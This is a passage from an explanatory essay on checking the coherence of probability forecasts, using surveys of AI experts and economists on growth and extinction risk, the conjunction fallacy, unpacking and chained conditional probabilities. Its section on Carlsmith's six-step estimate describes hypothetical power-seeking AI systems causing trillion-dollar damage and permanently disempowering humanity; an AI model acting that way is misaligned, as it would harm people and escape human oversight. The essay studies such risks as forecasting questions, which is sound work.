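| AI experts | 2.8% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Public | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The largest gap between conditional and unconditional answers is in the AI experts' forecasts for 2050. They gave the three scenarios probabilities of 38.1%, 45.9% and 16.1%, and their median growth forecasts for those scenarios were 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%. Weighted by probability, these medians average about 3.7%, but the experts' median unconditional forecast was 3.0%. Growth of 3.7% a year would make the economy about 20% larger after 25 years than growth of 3.0%.

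This can happen even if every AI expert is coherent. All 47 in the calculation had passed the range test, because Karger and colleagues had removed those who failed it. As the panel of three invented experts showed, group medians need not obey the law of total probability. AI experts also disagreed widely about growth under rapid progress. A quarter of them expected 10% or more in 2050, and another quarter expected 3.1% or less. Many of those expecting 10% or more will have a median below their weighted sum, like the person whose median was 3% and whose weighted sum was 3.65%.

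Some of the gap may still be a real inconsistency. AI experts may have started from recent growth, which had averaged 2.4% and which Karger and colleagues showed them alongside the question, and adjusted too little for their own beliefs about AI. Simply forgetting about rapid progress when they gave their unconditional forecasts would not explain the whole gap, because leaving that scenario out and dividing its 16% probability proportionally between the other two still gives 3.4%.

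The LEAP panel's answers have the same gap. The panel answered the same questions in February and early March 2026, and its 126 AI experts gave median probabilities of 20%, 55% and 23% for the three scenarios. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 in those scenarios were 2.3%, 3.0% and 4.0%, which imply about 3.1% overall. Their unconditional forecast was 2.5%, the same as that of the AI experts in the Karger survey, although LEAP's experts thought rapid progress more likely. This fits the idea that people's unconditional forecasts stay close to recent growth whatever they think of AI. But high-growth futures would also push the weighted sum above the median, so the published medians aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Comparing each person's unconditional forecast with their own weighted sum would help, especially if the survey also asked for their average expected growth,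 for which the sum test is exact.

The group calculation can also miss incoherence among individual forecasters. Before Karger and colleagues removed anyone, the public's median forecast for 2030 was 2.4% unconditionally and 3.8% under rapid progress. These medians look sensible, even though a quarter of the respondents had failed the range test.

### Why people's answers don't fit together

People give incoherent estimates even in short surveys about everyday news. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2011), in *What makes intensional estimates of probabilities inconsistent?*, paid volunteers online to estimate the chances of events that had never happened. In one problem, volunteers estimated the chance that terrorists will use a nuclear weapon in the next decade, the chance that terrorism will decrease substantially, the chance of both, and the chance of neither. The first three answers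 determine the fourth. Someone who answers 40%, 60% and 30% is giving a 70% chance to at least one of the events, so to be consistent she must answer 30% for neither.

The 18 volunteers in this experiment missed the required answer by 16 percentage points on average. When some of the earlier questions asked about an event not happening, such as terrorists not using a nuclear weapon, the average miss rose to between 29 and 34 points.

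Another experiment, with 19 volunteers, replaced some of the questions with conditional ones. The average miss was 24 points with no conditional questions, 36 with one, 35 with two and 59 with three. Khemlani and colleagues think that people answer conditional questions by the kind of comparison Miyamoto and colleagues proposed, and that these questions are harder because people have to keep both possibilities in mind.

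The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The samples were small, and the problem that had three conditional questions included one about an event given that another does not happen, so the negative may have caused much of the difficulty. Khemlani and colleagues also did not find the trend again in a similar study with a different final question. If negatives cause trouble, they matter for AI surveys, because people must suppose that something does not happen when the condition is "without major negative disruption", but not when it is "rapid progress".

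#### Random error

Large misses need not mean that people reason badly. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors along the way. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, set out how this would work. To judge how often it is cold, a person recalls a sample of days and counts the cold ones. Each time she checks a day, there is a small chance, d, that she misreads it and counts a cold day as not cold or the reverse. Her average estimate of an event with true probability P is then

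(1 − 2d) × P + d

If d is 10%, she will judge an event with a true probability of 5% to be 14% likely on average, and one with a true probability of 95% to be 86% likely. Errors pull estimates towards the middle because, when an event is rare, she has many more chances to count a day when it didn't happen than to miss a day when it did.

Under the model, some checks should fail badly. Suppose that half of all days are cold, 30% are cold and rainy, and 20% are cold and dry. With d at 10%, the forecaster will on average answer 50%, 34% and 26%. Her answers for the two kinds of cold day add up to 60%, more than her 50% for all cold days, because she made a separate set of errors for each kind. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with pairs of future events, the parts also exceeded the whole, adding up to nearly twice as much.

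The law of total probability, however, should hold on average. The person in the model judges how often rainy days and dry days are cold by sorting the days she remembers into a rainy pile and a dry pile, then counting the cold days in each. She puts some days in the wrong pile, but every day goes into one of the two, so the average of the piles' shares of cold days, weighted by pile size, is still the share of all remembered days that she counts as cold.

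Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, tested both predictions with students at University College Dublin. The students estimated 50 probabilities about the Irish weather, such as the chance that a randomly chosen day is cold if it is rainy. Sixty students gave usable answers, in two groups that saw different pairs of weather events. Their estimates for the two parts of an event added up to more than their estimate for the whole event, by 25 points in one group and 28 in the other. Measured against the law of total probability, their average error was −2 points in one group and +2 in the other.

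Individual answers fit the law much less closely than the averages did. The errors had a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups, so many students were far off, but their errors cancelled out in the average. If experts resemble these students, an expert who fails the sum test may still have understood the condition, and a group that passes may include many people who fail.

In its original form, the model could not explain why the conjunction fallacy sometimes occurs in more than half of answers. On some questions, over 85% of people commit it. Costello and Watts extended the model to account for these high rates. The model also describes judgments about Irish weather better than judgments about rapid AI progress, because students can recall many rainy days but have no memories of machines outperforming all software engineers.

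### Repairing the answers

Researchers who find incoherent answers can ask again, drop them, or adjust them by formula. They can also keep every answer but give less weight to people whose answers are incoherent.

#### Asking again and dropping

Asking the respondent again is especially useful because she knows what she meant. If her answers are 2% under slow progress, 4% under rapid progress and 5% unconditionally, no formula can determine which figure is wrong. But researchers may push people towards the majority view through their choice of whom to contact. Under Flag 4, for example, they invite a respondent to reconsider because more than 85% of participants disagree with her. Karger and colleagues found that growth forecasts usually became slightly more conservative after their checks, which could reflect this pressure, but labour force participation forecasts tended to become slightly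 more extreme.

Dropping answers is simple, but it can change who the sample represents. The public's results show the effect of dropping alone, since nobody invited them to revise their answers. Dropping lowered their median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress from 5.0% to 4.5%, so the people who failed the range test tended to expect higher growth than those who passed.

#### Adjusting

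The usual formula replaces a person's answers with the nearest coherent set, the one with the smallest sum of squared changes, as Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. The expert whose answers a bettor could exploit gave 40% to "A and C", 2% to "A and not C" and 50% to A. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall 8 points short. The formula raises each of the first two by 2⅔ points and lowers the third by 2⅔, which gives 42⅔%, 4⅔% and 47⅓%.

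When answers only need to add up, this adjustment always reduces squared error. The outcomes obey the rules of probability whatever happens, so moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set brings them closer to the outcomes. The improvement can be tiny. If A and C both happen, the expert's total squared error falls from 0.610 to 0.608, and it falls by the same amount under any other outcome.

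The adjustment also cannot recover what she believed. If 40% and 2% were her considered answers and 50% was a slip, the right figure for A is 42%, but the formula gives 47⅓%. The guarantee does not cover conditional forecasts, because checking them requires multiplying answers as well as adding them.

#### Weighting

Predd and colleagues (2008) point out in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* that simple averaging works properly only if each expert is coherent and answers every question. They combined coherence with averaging, which made group forecasts about sports and the economy more accurate.

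Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) developed the idea in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*. They used nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. They adjusted the answers to make them coherent, giving more weight to people who seemed more credible. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than forecasts adjusted the same way without weights.

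One of their formulas gives each person a weight of e^(−βι), where ι is the distance between her original answers and the nearest coherent ones, and the researchers choose β. The expert with the 8-point gap has a distance of about 0.046. With β at 10, her weight is 0.63, compared with 1 for a perfectly coherent person. With β at 100, it is 0.01, so her answers barely count.

Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, used the approach on general-knowledge questions. They asked 58 psychology students for the probabilities of four related statements on each of 60 topics. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Both adjusting the answers and weighting people by coherence made the group's judgments more accurate.

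Collins and colleagues reanalysed these answers, along with those of 2,858 people who had worked with statistical information. Weighting by coherence helped in both kinds of task, but not always. It helped less when the question format made coherence trivial, because nearly everyone was then coherent and the weights carried little information. Very strong weighting sometimes reduced accuracy, and coherence on one task was a poor predictor of accuracy on another.

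These findings make it doubtful that weighting would help much with forecasts of AI in 2050. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, and her answers will be coherent because she knows the fact. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about economic growth in 2050, and an economist can use a calculator to make her forecasts coherent while being wrong about all of them. Still, coherence may indicate care, and Collins and colleagues cite research that found superforecasters more coherent than other forecasters.

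### How much the checks changed the survey

Karger and colleagues respond to worries about incoherence by saying that their checks made little difference to the aggregate results. This is right for the unconditional forecasts of GDP growth. The economists' median was 2.5% for both 2030 and 2050, before and after the checks. The largest change was in the public's forecast for 2050, which fell from 3.0% to 2.8%.

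The forecasts under rapid progress changed more:

| Group | 2030 before | 2030 after | 2050 before | 2050 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 4.0% | 3.7% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3.9% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% |

Seven of the eight figures fell. The falls are small next to the uncertainty in the medians, since the 95% confidence interval for the economists' 3.3% runs from 3.0% to 3.9%. They matter more for estimating how much extra growth people expect from rapid progress. For superforecasters in 2050, the checks reduced this apparent effect by a quarter, as the difference between the rapid and unconditional forecasts fell from 2.0 points to 1.5. The economists' 2050 figure fell by just as much, from 4.0% to 3.5%, when Karger and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the experience and location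 of the economists they had invited.

The stable medians are also less reassuring than they seem, because the checks were lenient. An expert could pass the range test with an unconditional forecast far from her weighted sum, and this would almost never trigger Flag 1. The AI experts' median for 2050 was 3.0% before and after the checks, but their answers about the three scenarios implied a figure closer to 3.7% both times.

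## Multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities

A forecaster can also build an unconditional forecast out of conditional ones. She splits the outcome into the steps that would lead to it, estimates the chance of each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. For three steps the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of getting out of committee, an 80% chance of winning the floor vote if it does, and a 90% chance of getting the president's signature if it wins. Its chance of becoming law is 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 36%. The 80% applies only to bills that have already gotten out of committee. A forecaster who instead used the chance that an average bill would win a floor vote, say 40%, would get 18%.

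The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it always holds, but people can misuse it by putting in the wrong numbers. They can also misuse it by treating the product as the probability of the outcome when the outcome could happen without one of the steps. The product is then only a minimum.

The coloured-shapes experiment gives one reason to favour chains. The students' large errors were in their estimates of combinations, and a chain doesn't require such estimates.

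### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a chain of conditional probabilities to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. The steps concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans.

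| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
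| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith puts step 4 as high as 65% because the estimate is conditional on steps 2 and 3. If those hold, people are probably building systems that would seek power and that somebody is tempted to deploy anyway.

He rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps, such as one caused by a system someone built out of scientific curiosity. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the answer ranged from about 1 to 40%. In a note from May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The report keeps the original figures for the six steps, so a reader cannot tell which he changed.

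The 5% already includes a 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. A reader who regards step 1 as settled should drop it, which leaves five steps that multiply to 8%. But she shouldn't simply reuse Carlsmith's figures for those steps. He remarks under step 3 that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for, and someone who expects the systems by 2030 has much less time.

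#### The reviewers

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, asked other people to estimate the same steps. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects figures from 12 reviewers and, through the forecasting company Good Judgment, from 21 superforecasters. The 12 reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The table shows four of these reviewers, along with the superforecasters' medians after a final round of updating in May 2023. The last two columns show the product of each person's estimates for the steps and the overall estimate that person gave.

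| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
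| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

A chain lets readers see where people disagree, just as the question about an economic boom did for two economists with the same overall forecast. Kokotajlo's product is more than 100 times Garfinkel's, though their estimates for any one step never differ by more than a factor of five. Thorstad's total is tiny almost entirely because of two steps. The superforecasters thought steps 1 to 3 were more likely than Carlsmith did and steps 4 to 6 much less likely. They mostly agreed that dangerous systems were coming but doubted that the systems would do lasting harm.

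The superforecasters' 0.2% is a product of medians, so it may not match any one forecaster's overall view, as with the panel of three invented experts. They also answered a shorter chain of questions, giving a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence will exist by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that losing control of it will lead to extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential by 2200. Those multiply to 2.4%, which is higher than their 1% for 2070. The later deadline could explain the difference, but so could the smaller number of steps.

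### How quickly a chain shrinks

A forecaster who thinks each of six steps is 70% likely gets 0.7⁶, or 12%. At 80% per step she gets 26%, and at 90% she gets 53%. The difference between 70% and 80% looks small on any one step, but over six steps it more than doubles the result. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five estimates by ten points would have made his total 12%, and lowering each by ten points would have made it 2%.

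The total depends on the number of steps as well as the probability given to each. Suppose the forecaster divides a 70% step into two equally likely halves. To keep her total unchanged, she must give each half about 84%, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.70. If she instead judges each half likely but far from certain and writes 70% again, the two multiply to 49%, and her forecast for the outcome falls even though she has learned nothing new.

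The choice of which outcome to divide into steps can matter even more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, argued that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If catastrophe requires six steps and each is 80% likely, the chance of catastrophe is 26%. If survival instead requires six things to go right and each is 80% likely, the chance of catastrophe is 74%. A person who writes 80% for anything that seems probable will therefore arrive at 26% or 74%, depending on which outcome she is asked to divide.

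### The multiple-stage objection

Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in a 2016 Facebook post that nobody should make forecasts this way. He calls the practice the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver.

In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages in Silver's argument: a crowded early phase, closer scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame at the convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at about 75%.

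Yudkowsky thinks Silver pictured the later stages as they looked in August instead of asking what he would believe about Trump if Trump had already won New Hampshire and outlasted most of his rivals. A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. A forecaster thinks a candidate is 80% likely to be a passing fad, with a 35% chance of surviving each stage, and 20% likely to be a real contender, with a 90% chance at each.

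| Stage | Chance, if she keeps her original beliefs | Chance, if she learns from the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 46% | 57% |
| 3 | 46% | 69% |
| 4 | 46% | 80% |
| 5 | 46% | 85% |
| 6 | 46% | 88% |
| All six | 1% | 11% |

Fads rarely survive four stages, so after the fourth she should be 92% sure that the candidate is a contender. The right-hand column gives the correct answer. The left-hand column shows what she gets if she treats each condition as imposed from outside and so never raises her initial estimate of the candidate's strength. A forecaster multiplying a chain therefore has to use the observational reading of every condition, even when she would prefer the interventional reading for a policy question.

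Yudkowsky suspects that people who know this still don't update enough, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than living through one. He adds that people leave out other routes to the outcome and avoid figures near 0% or 100%, and that someone who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages. To match the markets' 75% in March 2016, a forecaster would have needed about 80% for the delegates and 90% for the convention, which would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read that most people are overconfident.

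Two of Carlsmith's reviewers had overall views that fit the objection. Garfinkel was surprised that his steps produced 0.4%. He would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent, and he thought the difference might be a sign of downward bias. Kokotajlo said that his real view was more pessimistic than his six steps implied, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Both were giving opinions about their own answers, and neither has a record showing that his direct estimate is more accurate.

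#### How much the Trump forecast proves

Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes Silver's list of his later forecasts, which rose to 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December, and 12% or 13% in early January. He did not base these early figures on a statistical model, which he thought might have been most of the problem. A MetaFilter post, *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), quotes his conclusion that 2% or 5% had been too low but 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate".

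That would still have been a forecast that Trump would probably lose, and one nomination cannot show which low figure was right. Improbable events happen all the time, as Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* points out. If one forecaster had said 2% and another 12%, Trump's nomination would favour the second by six to one. That would be a fair reason to trust her more, but a single lucky guess can produce the same odds.

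The comparison with the markets is also a little unfair to Silver, because the traders knew the size of Trump's victories and how weak his remaining rivals were. Silver's figure for the last two stages had to cover every way of passing the first four, including narrow wins that would have left Trump vulnerable. Even so, 25% seems too low for a candidate who had passed four stages.

### The defence of chains

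Yudkowsky's other target was Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the chances of many things that must go right for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) to work. Kaufman replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided before building the model what probability would persuade him to sign up. He also says that all his figures were conditional on the earlier steps. He thinks people have little to go on when they estimate something large and uncertain, and that a chain makes them think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy.

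The example of the students with assignments supports his point, because giving a probability to each stage of the plan would have made them consider what could go wrong.

However, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out how hard Kaufman's task was. Kaufman's model gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds at nearly every later step. Kaufman would have had to work out effects like this for roughly 30 risks.

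Carlsmith concedes that a chain can mislead people in most of the ways Yudkowsky describes, but argues that shorter arguments have the opposite fault, because someone who judges the outcome directly can overlook how much has to happen first. Some outcomes require many steps, and leaving one out of a chain amounts to giving it a probability of 100%. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better.

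To check his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps. He gave a 65% chance that building the systems becomes feasible, a 35% chance that safe ones are much harder to build, and a 20% chance that the unsafe ones then cause the catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, nearly the same as before. He admits this is a weak test, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his figures consistent. The superforecasters answered a question about whether the product of their steps differed from the estimate they would have given directly, and in which direction. Most of their overall estimates equal the products of their steps, so they provide no separate check. Two are much higher, at 15% against a product of 0.4% and 5% against a product of 0.007%. These two forecasters either distrusted the chain or misread one of the questions.

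#### What would settle the dispute

An experiment would need many questions that resolve within a year or so, such as whether a company will complete a merger or a regulator will approve a drug. Researchers would write the steps, so that forecasters could not add extra ones, and would check that each step is necessary for the event. They would randomly assign forecasters to give one overall probability, a three-step chain or a six-step chain. If the objection is right, the multiplied probabilities will be lower than the actual frequency of the events, and the gap will be larger for six steps than for three.

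Testing whether these products are too low takes many questions when the probabilities are small. If the six-step products average 5% across 200 unrelated questions, about ten of the events should happen. Twenty would be strong evidence that the products are too low, but 13 could easily be luck. The direct forecasts also need scoring, because the products could be too low and still be more accurate.

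Nobody can run this test on catastrophes in 2070, and a method that works for mergers might fail for events without precedent. Forecasters can still learn from the steps that resolve early. If Carlsmith's first two steps come true, a reader can compare his conditional 40% for step 3 with the probabilities he and others give it then.

### When the longer story seems likelier

A person who judges a whole story at once tends to make the opposite mistake. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named it the conjunction fallacy. Miyamoto and colleagues' students made this error about the New York holiday. In the best-known example, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. Most people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller",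 even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the description said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

They found the same mistake in forecasts. In July 1982 they surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension of relations. They also asked the forecasters about oil and 245 Canadian students about a flood, again with separate groups for each version.

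| Event alone | Estimate | Event with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland, and relations suspended | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California causes such a flood | 3.1% |

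The figures are geometric means. An event must be at least as likely as the same event combined with a particular cause, but the mean estimate was higher every time the cause was included, and more than three times as high for the diplomatic break. No individual gave contradictory estimates, because nobody saw both versions.

Tversky and Kahneman found that mentioning a cause tends to raise an estimate when the cause would explain the event, seems fairly likely, and doesn't come to mind unprompted. They suspect that the oil example showed a smaller effect because anyone who imagines a collapse in oil consumption already thinks of high prices. They also think that people find it natural to judge how likely the effect is given the cause, and that this higher conditional probability raises their estimate of the two together.

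It isn't clear which group of forecasters was further from the truth. If a forecaster puts the chance of an invasion at 1% and the chance of a diplomatic break after an invasion at 30%, the chance of both is 0.3%. She must give the break alone at least that much, which is double what the first group gave. On those figures, much of the error came from the shorter question, which didn't bring Poland to mind. A detailed scenario can cause errors, but it sometimes corrects a forecast that was too low because the forecaster overlooked a way the event could happen.

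The same paper offers some support for breaking a question into parts. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% wrongly gave the second a higher figure. The error rate was 31% when students were first asked what percentage were over 55, 25% when they were asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages, and 11% with both changes.

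### Unpacking

A forecaster can divide an outcome into steps that must all happen or into alternatives, any one of which would be enough. Dividing it into alternatives, which psychologists call unpacking, usually raises the total estimated probability.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people judge descriptions of events, and that a description gains support from whatever evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

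s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description. A description that lists its parts gets at least as much support as one that doesn't, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid. In one of their experiments, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States come from natural causes. Others gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, which add up to 73%.

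The formula also implies that describing one side in more detail raises the probability an expert gives it. Suppose an expert's support is 60 for the claim that machines will do every task by 2047 and also 60 for its denial, so she answers 50%. If the question mentions wars, export controls and technical dead ends, support for the denial might rise to 90, and her answer would fall to 60/150, or 40%. If it instead lists several ways AI could advance quickly, support for the claim might rise to 90 and her answer to 60%.

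Expertise doesn't prevent this. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Donald Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Some saw a list of two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Others saw the same list with three more diagnoses added. They gave the added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, though these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

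In another experiment, the researchers described a man in hospital with a heart attack and asked each of four groups of physicians for the probability of a different outcome. The outcomes were dying during this stay, leaving hospital but dying within a year, living between one and ten years, and living longer than ten. Exactly one of the four has to happen, but the groups' average probabilities added up to 164%.

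The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar effect among experts on politics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which experts considered detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. As they divided the possibilities more finely, their probabilities summed to more than one. The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but they found it easier to believe in each new scenario. Asking experts to imagine more scenarios therefore won't necessarily make their forecasts more accurate unless somebody also makes the probabilities sum to one.

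#### One cause for both errors

Multiplying the steps of a chain gives too low a probability, and adding up a list of separate routes gives too high a one, partly because people avoid extreme probabilities. If the pull towards the middle in Costello and Watts's model also affects conditional answers, a step that is truly 95% likely would be judged 86% likely. A chain of six such steps would then come out at 0.86⁶, or 40%, instead of 74%. Four separate routes that are each truly 5% likely would be judged 14% likely each, for a total of 56% instead of 20%.

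### Which way a detailed condition pushes

Detail has different effects depending on what it describes and how many numbers the respondent has to give.

| What the detail does | Likely effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a plausible cause, and the respondent judges the story as a whole | Up | The invasion of Poland |
| Lists separate ways the event could happen, and the respondent judges each | Total goes up | Heart disease, cancer and other natural causes |
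| Lists obstacles that the respondent must allow for | Down | War, a pandemic or an economic crisis |
| Lists necessary steps, and the respondent judges each | Product goes down | Silver's six stages |
| Names far-fetched examples | Sometimes down | Unusual diseases standing for "natural causes" |

The last row comes from experiments that the psychologist Steven Sloman and colleagues published in 2004. People who read a list of rare natural causes ending in "or any other natural cause" gave a lower probability than people who read only "natural causes". Weak examples seem to draw attention away from the strong ones.

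Some of the shift in a conditional forecast is correct, because a coherent expert who thinks rapid AI progress makes a catastrophe more likely should give it a higher probability when told to assume rapid progress. But a vivid scenario may move her further than her beliefs justify, or still influence her when she gives her unconditional forecast. Karger and colleagues' detailed rapid scenario is more vivid than the statement "AI progress is rapid" and probably easier to believe.

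A clause that removes obstacles, such as "assuming no disruption", pushes a forecast up only if the expert had been counting those obstacles.

For a question like Carlsmith's, a single forecast of a story in which AI systems slip out of control, do trillions of dollars of damage and take over is likely to be too high, and the product of the probabilities of its six steps is likely to be too low. A survey can randomly assign half its panel to each method and publish both answers. If the answers are close, the format matters little, but if they differ by a factor of five, as Garfinkel's did, readers should treat neither as an expert's settled opinion.

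## Checking whether answers change when the question gets narrower or wider

Adding a deadline, a cause or another step to a question makes the event narrower, so its probability should fall or stay the same. People often give nearly the same answer anyway, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In the best-known example, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 migratory birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000.

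Scope insensitivity can lead an expert to give the same forecast with or without a condition. Suppose she thinks AI has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050, and that licensing large models would halve the risk. If asked to assume licensing, she should answer 4%. But if her 8% mostly reflects how worried she is about AI, she may answer 8% again. A reader comparing the two answers would wrongly conclude that she thinks licensing wouldn't reduce the risk.

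Researchers can give a narrow version of a question to one randomly chosen group and a wide version to another, then compare the median forecasts. If everyone would give the narrow event a probability no higher than the wide one, the narrow event's median should be no higher either, except by chance in how people were assigned to groups. This holds even though group medians need not obey the law of total probability.

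### Three months or six

In early 2012 the Syrian army was suffering mass defections, but Bashar al-Assad's regime still had well-armed supporters and powerful allies. The psychologist Barbara Mellers asked one random group of superforecasters how likely the regime was to fall within three months, and another how likely it was to fall within six. She did the same with regular forecasters.

| | Falls within three months | Falls within six months | Implied chance for months four to six, if it survives the first three |
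|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 11% |

The regular forecasters' answers are consistent with each other only if a regime that survived the first three months would be almost safe for the next three. If the risk had stayed constant, a 40% chance of falling within three months would have meant a 64% chance within six. The superforecasters' 15% would have meant 28%, close to the 24% they gave.

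Daniel Kahneman had predicted that forecasters would mostly ignore the time span. He thought they would replace the hard question with an easier one, weighing the arguments for and against the regime's fall, feeling that the two sides were roughly balanced, and reporting that feeling as a probability whatever the deadline. The superforecasters' answers surprised him. The Syrian question was an extreme case. On Mellers's other questions, regular forecasters did respond to the time span, but less than they should have.

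People find it easier to adjust their estimates to the time span when they see several spans at once. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports an online study of 395 people in the United States, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. Anyone who sees those questions together can tell that the numbers have to rise. The study doesn't show whether people asked only about 500 years would also have said 20%.

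### Three versions of the extinction question

AI Impacts ran a test of this kind in 2023, when it gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction at random. All three asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers:

| What causes it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
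|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median forecast for extinction through loss of control was twice as high.

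The medians exaggerate the difference. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median tends to jump from 5% to 10%, and only 51.4% of the loss-of-control group gave 10% or more. The means differ by 3.2 points, or about a fifth. This is still 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so luck in assigning people to groups is an unlikely explanation. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, when about 150 people answered each version.

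Naming a cause may have made the story easier to believe, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in Istanbul. Or some respondents may have read "human inability to control" as a condition to assume rather than a limit on which outcomes to count, which would have raised their answers. AI Impacts could test the second explanation by explicitly asking another group to suppose that people have lost control. If that group also gave about 10%, many respondents probably read the original question as conditional.

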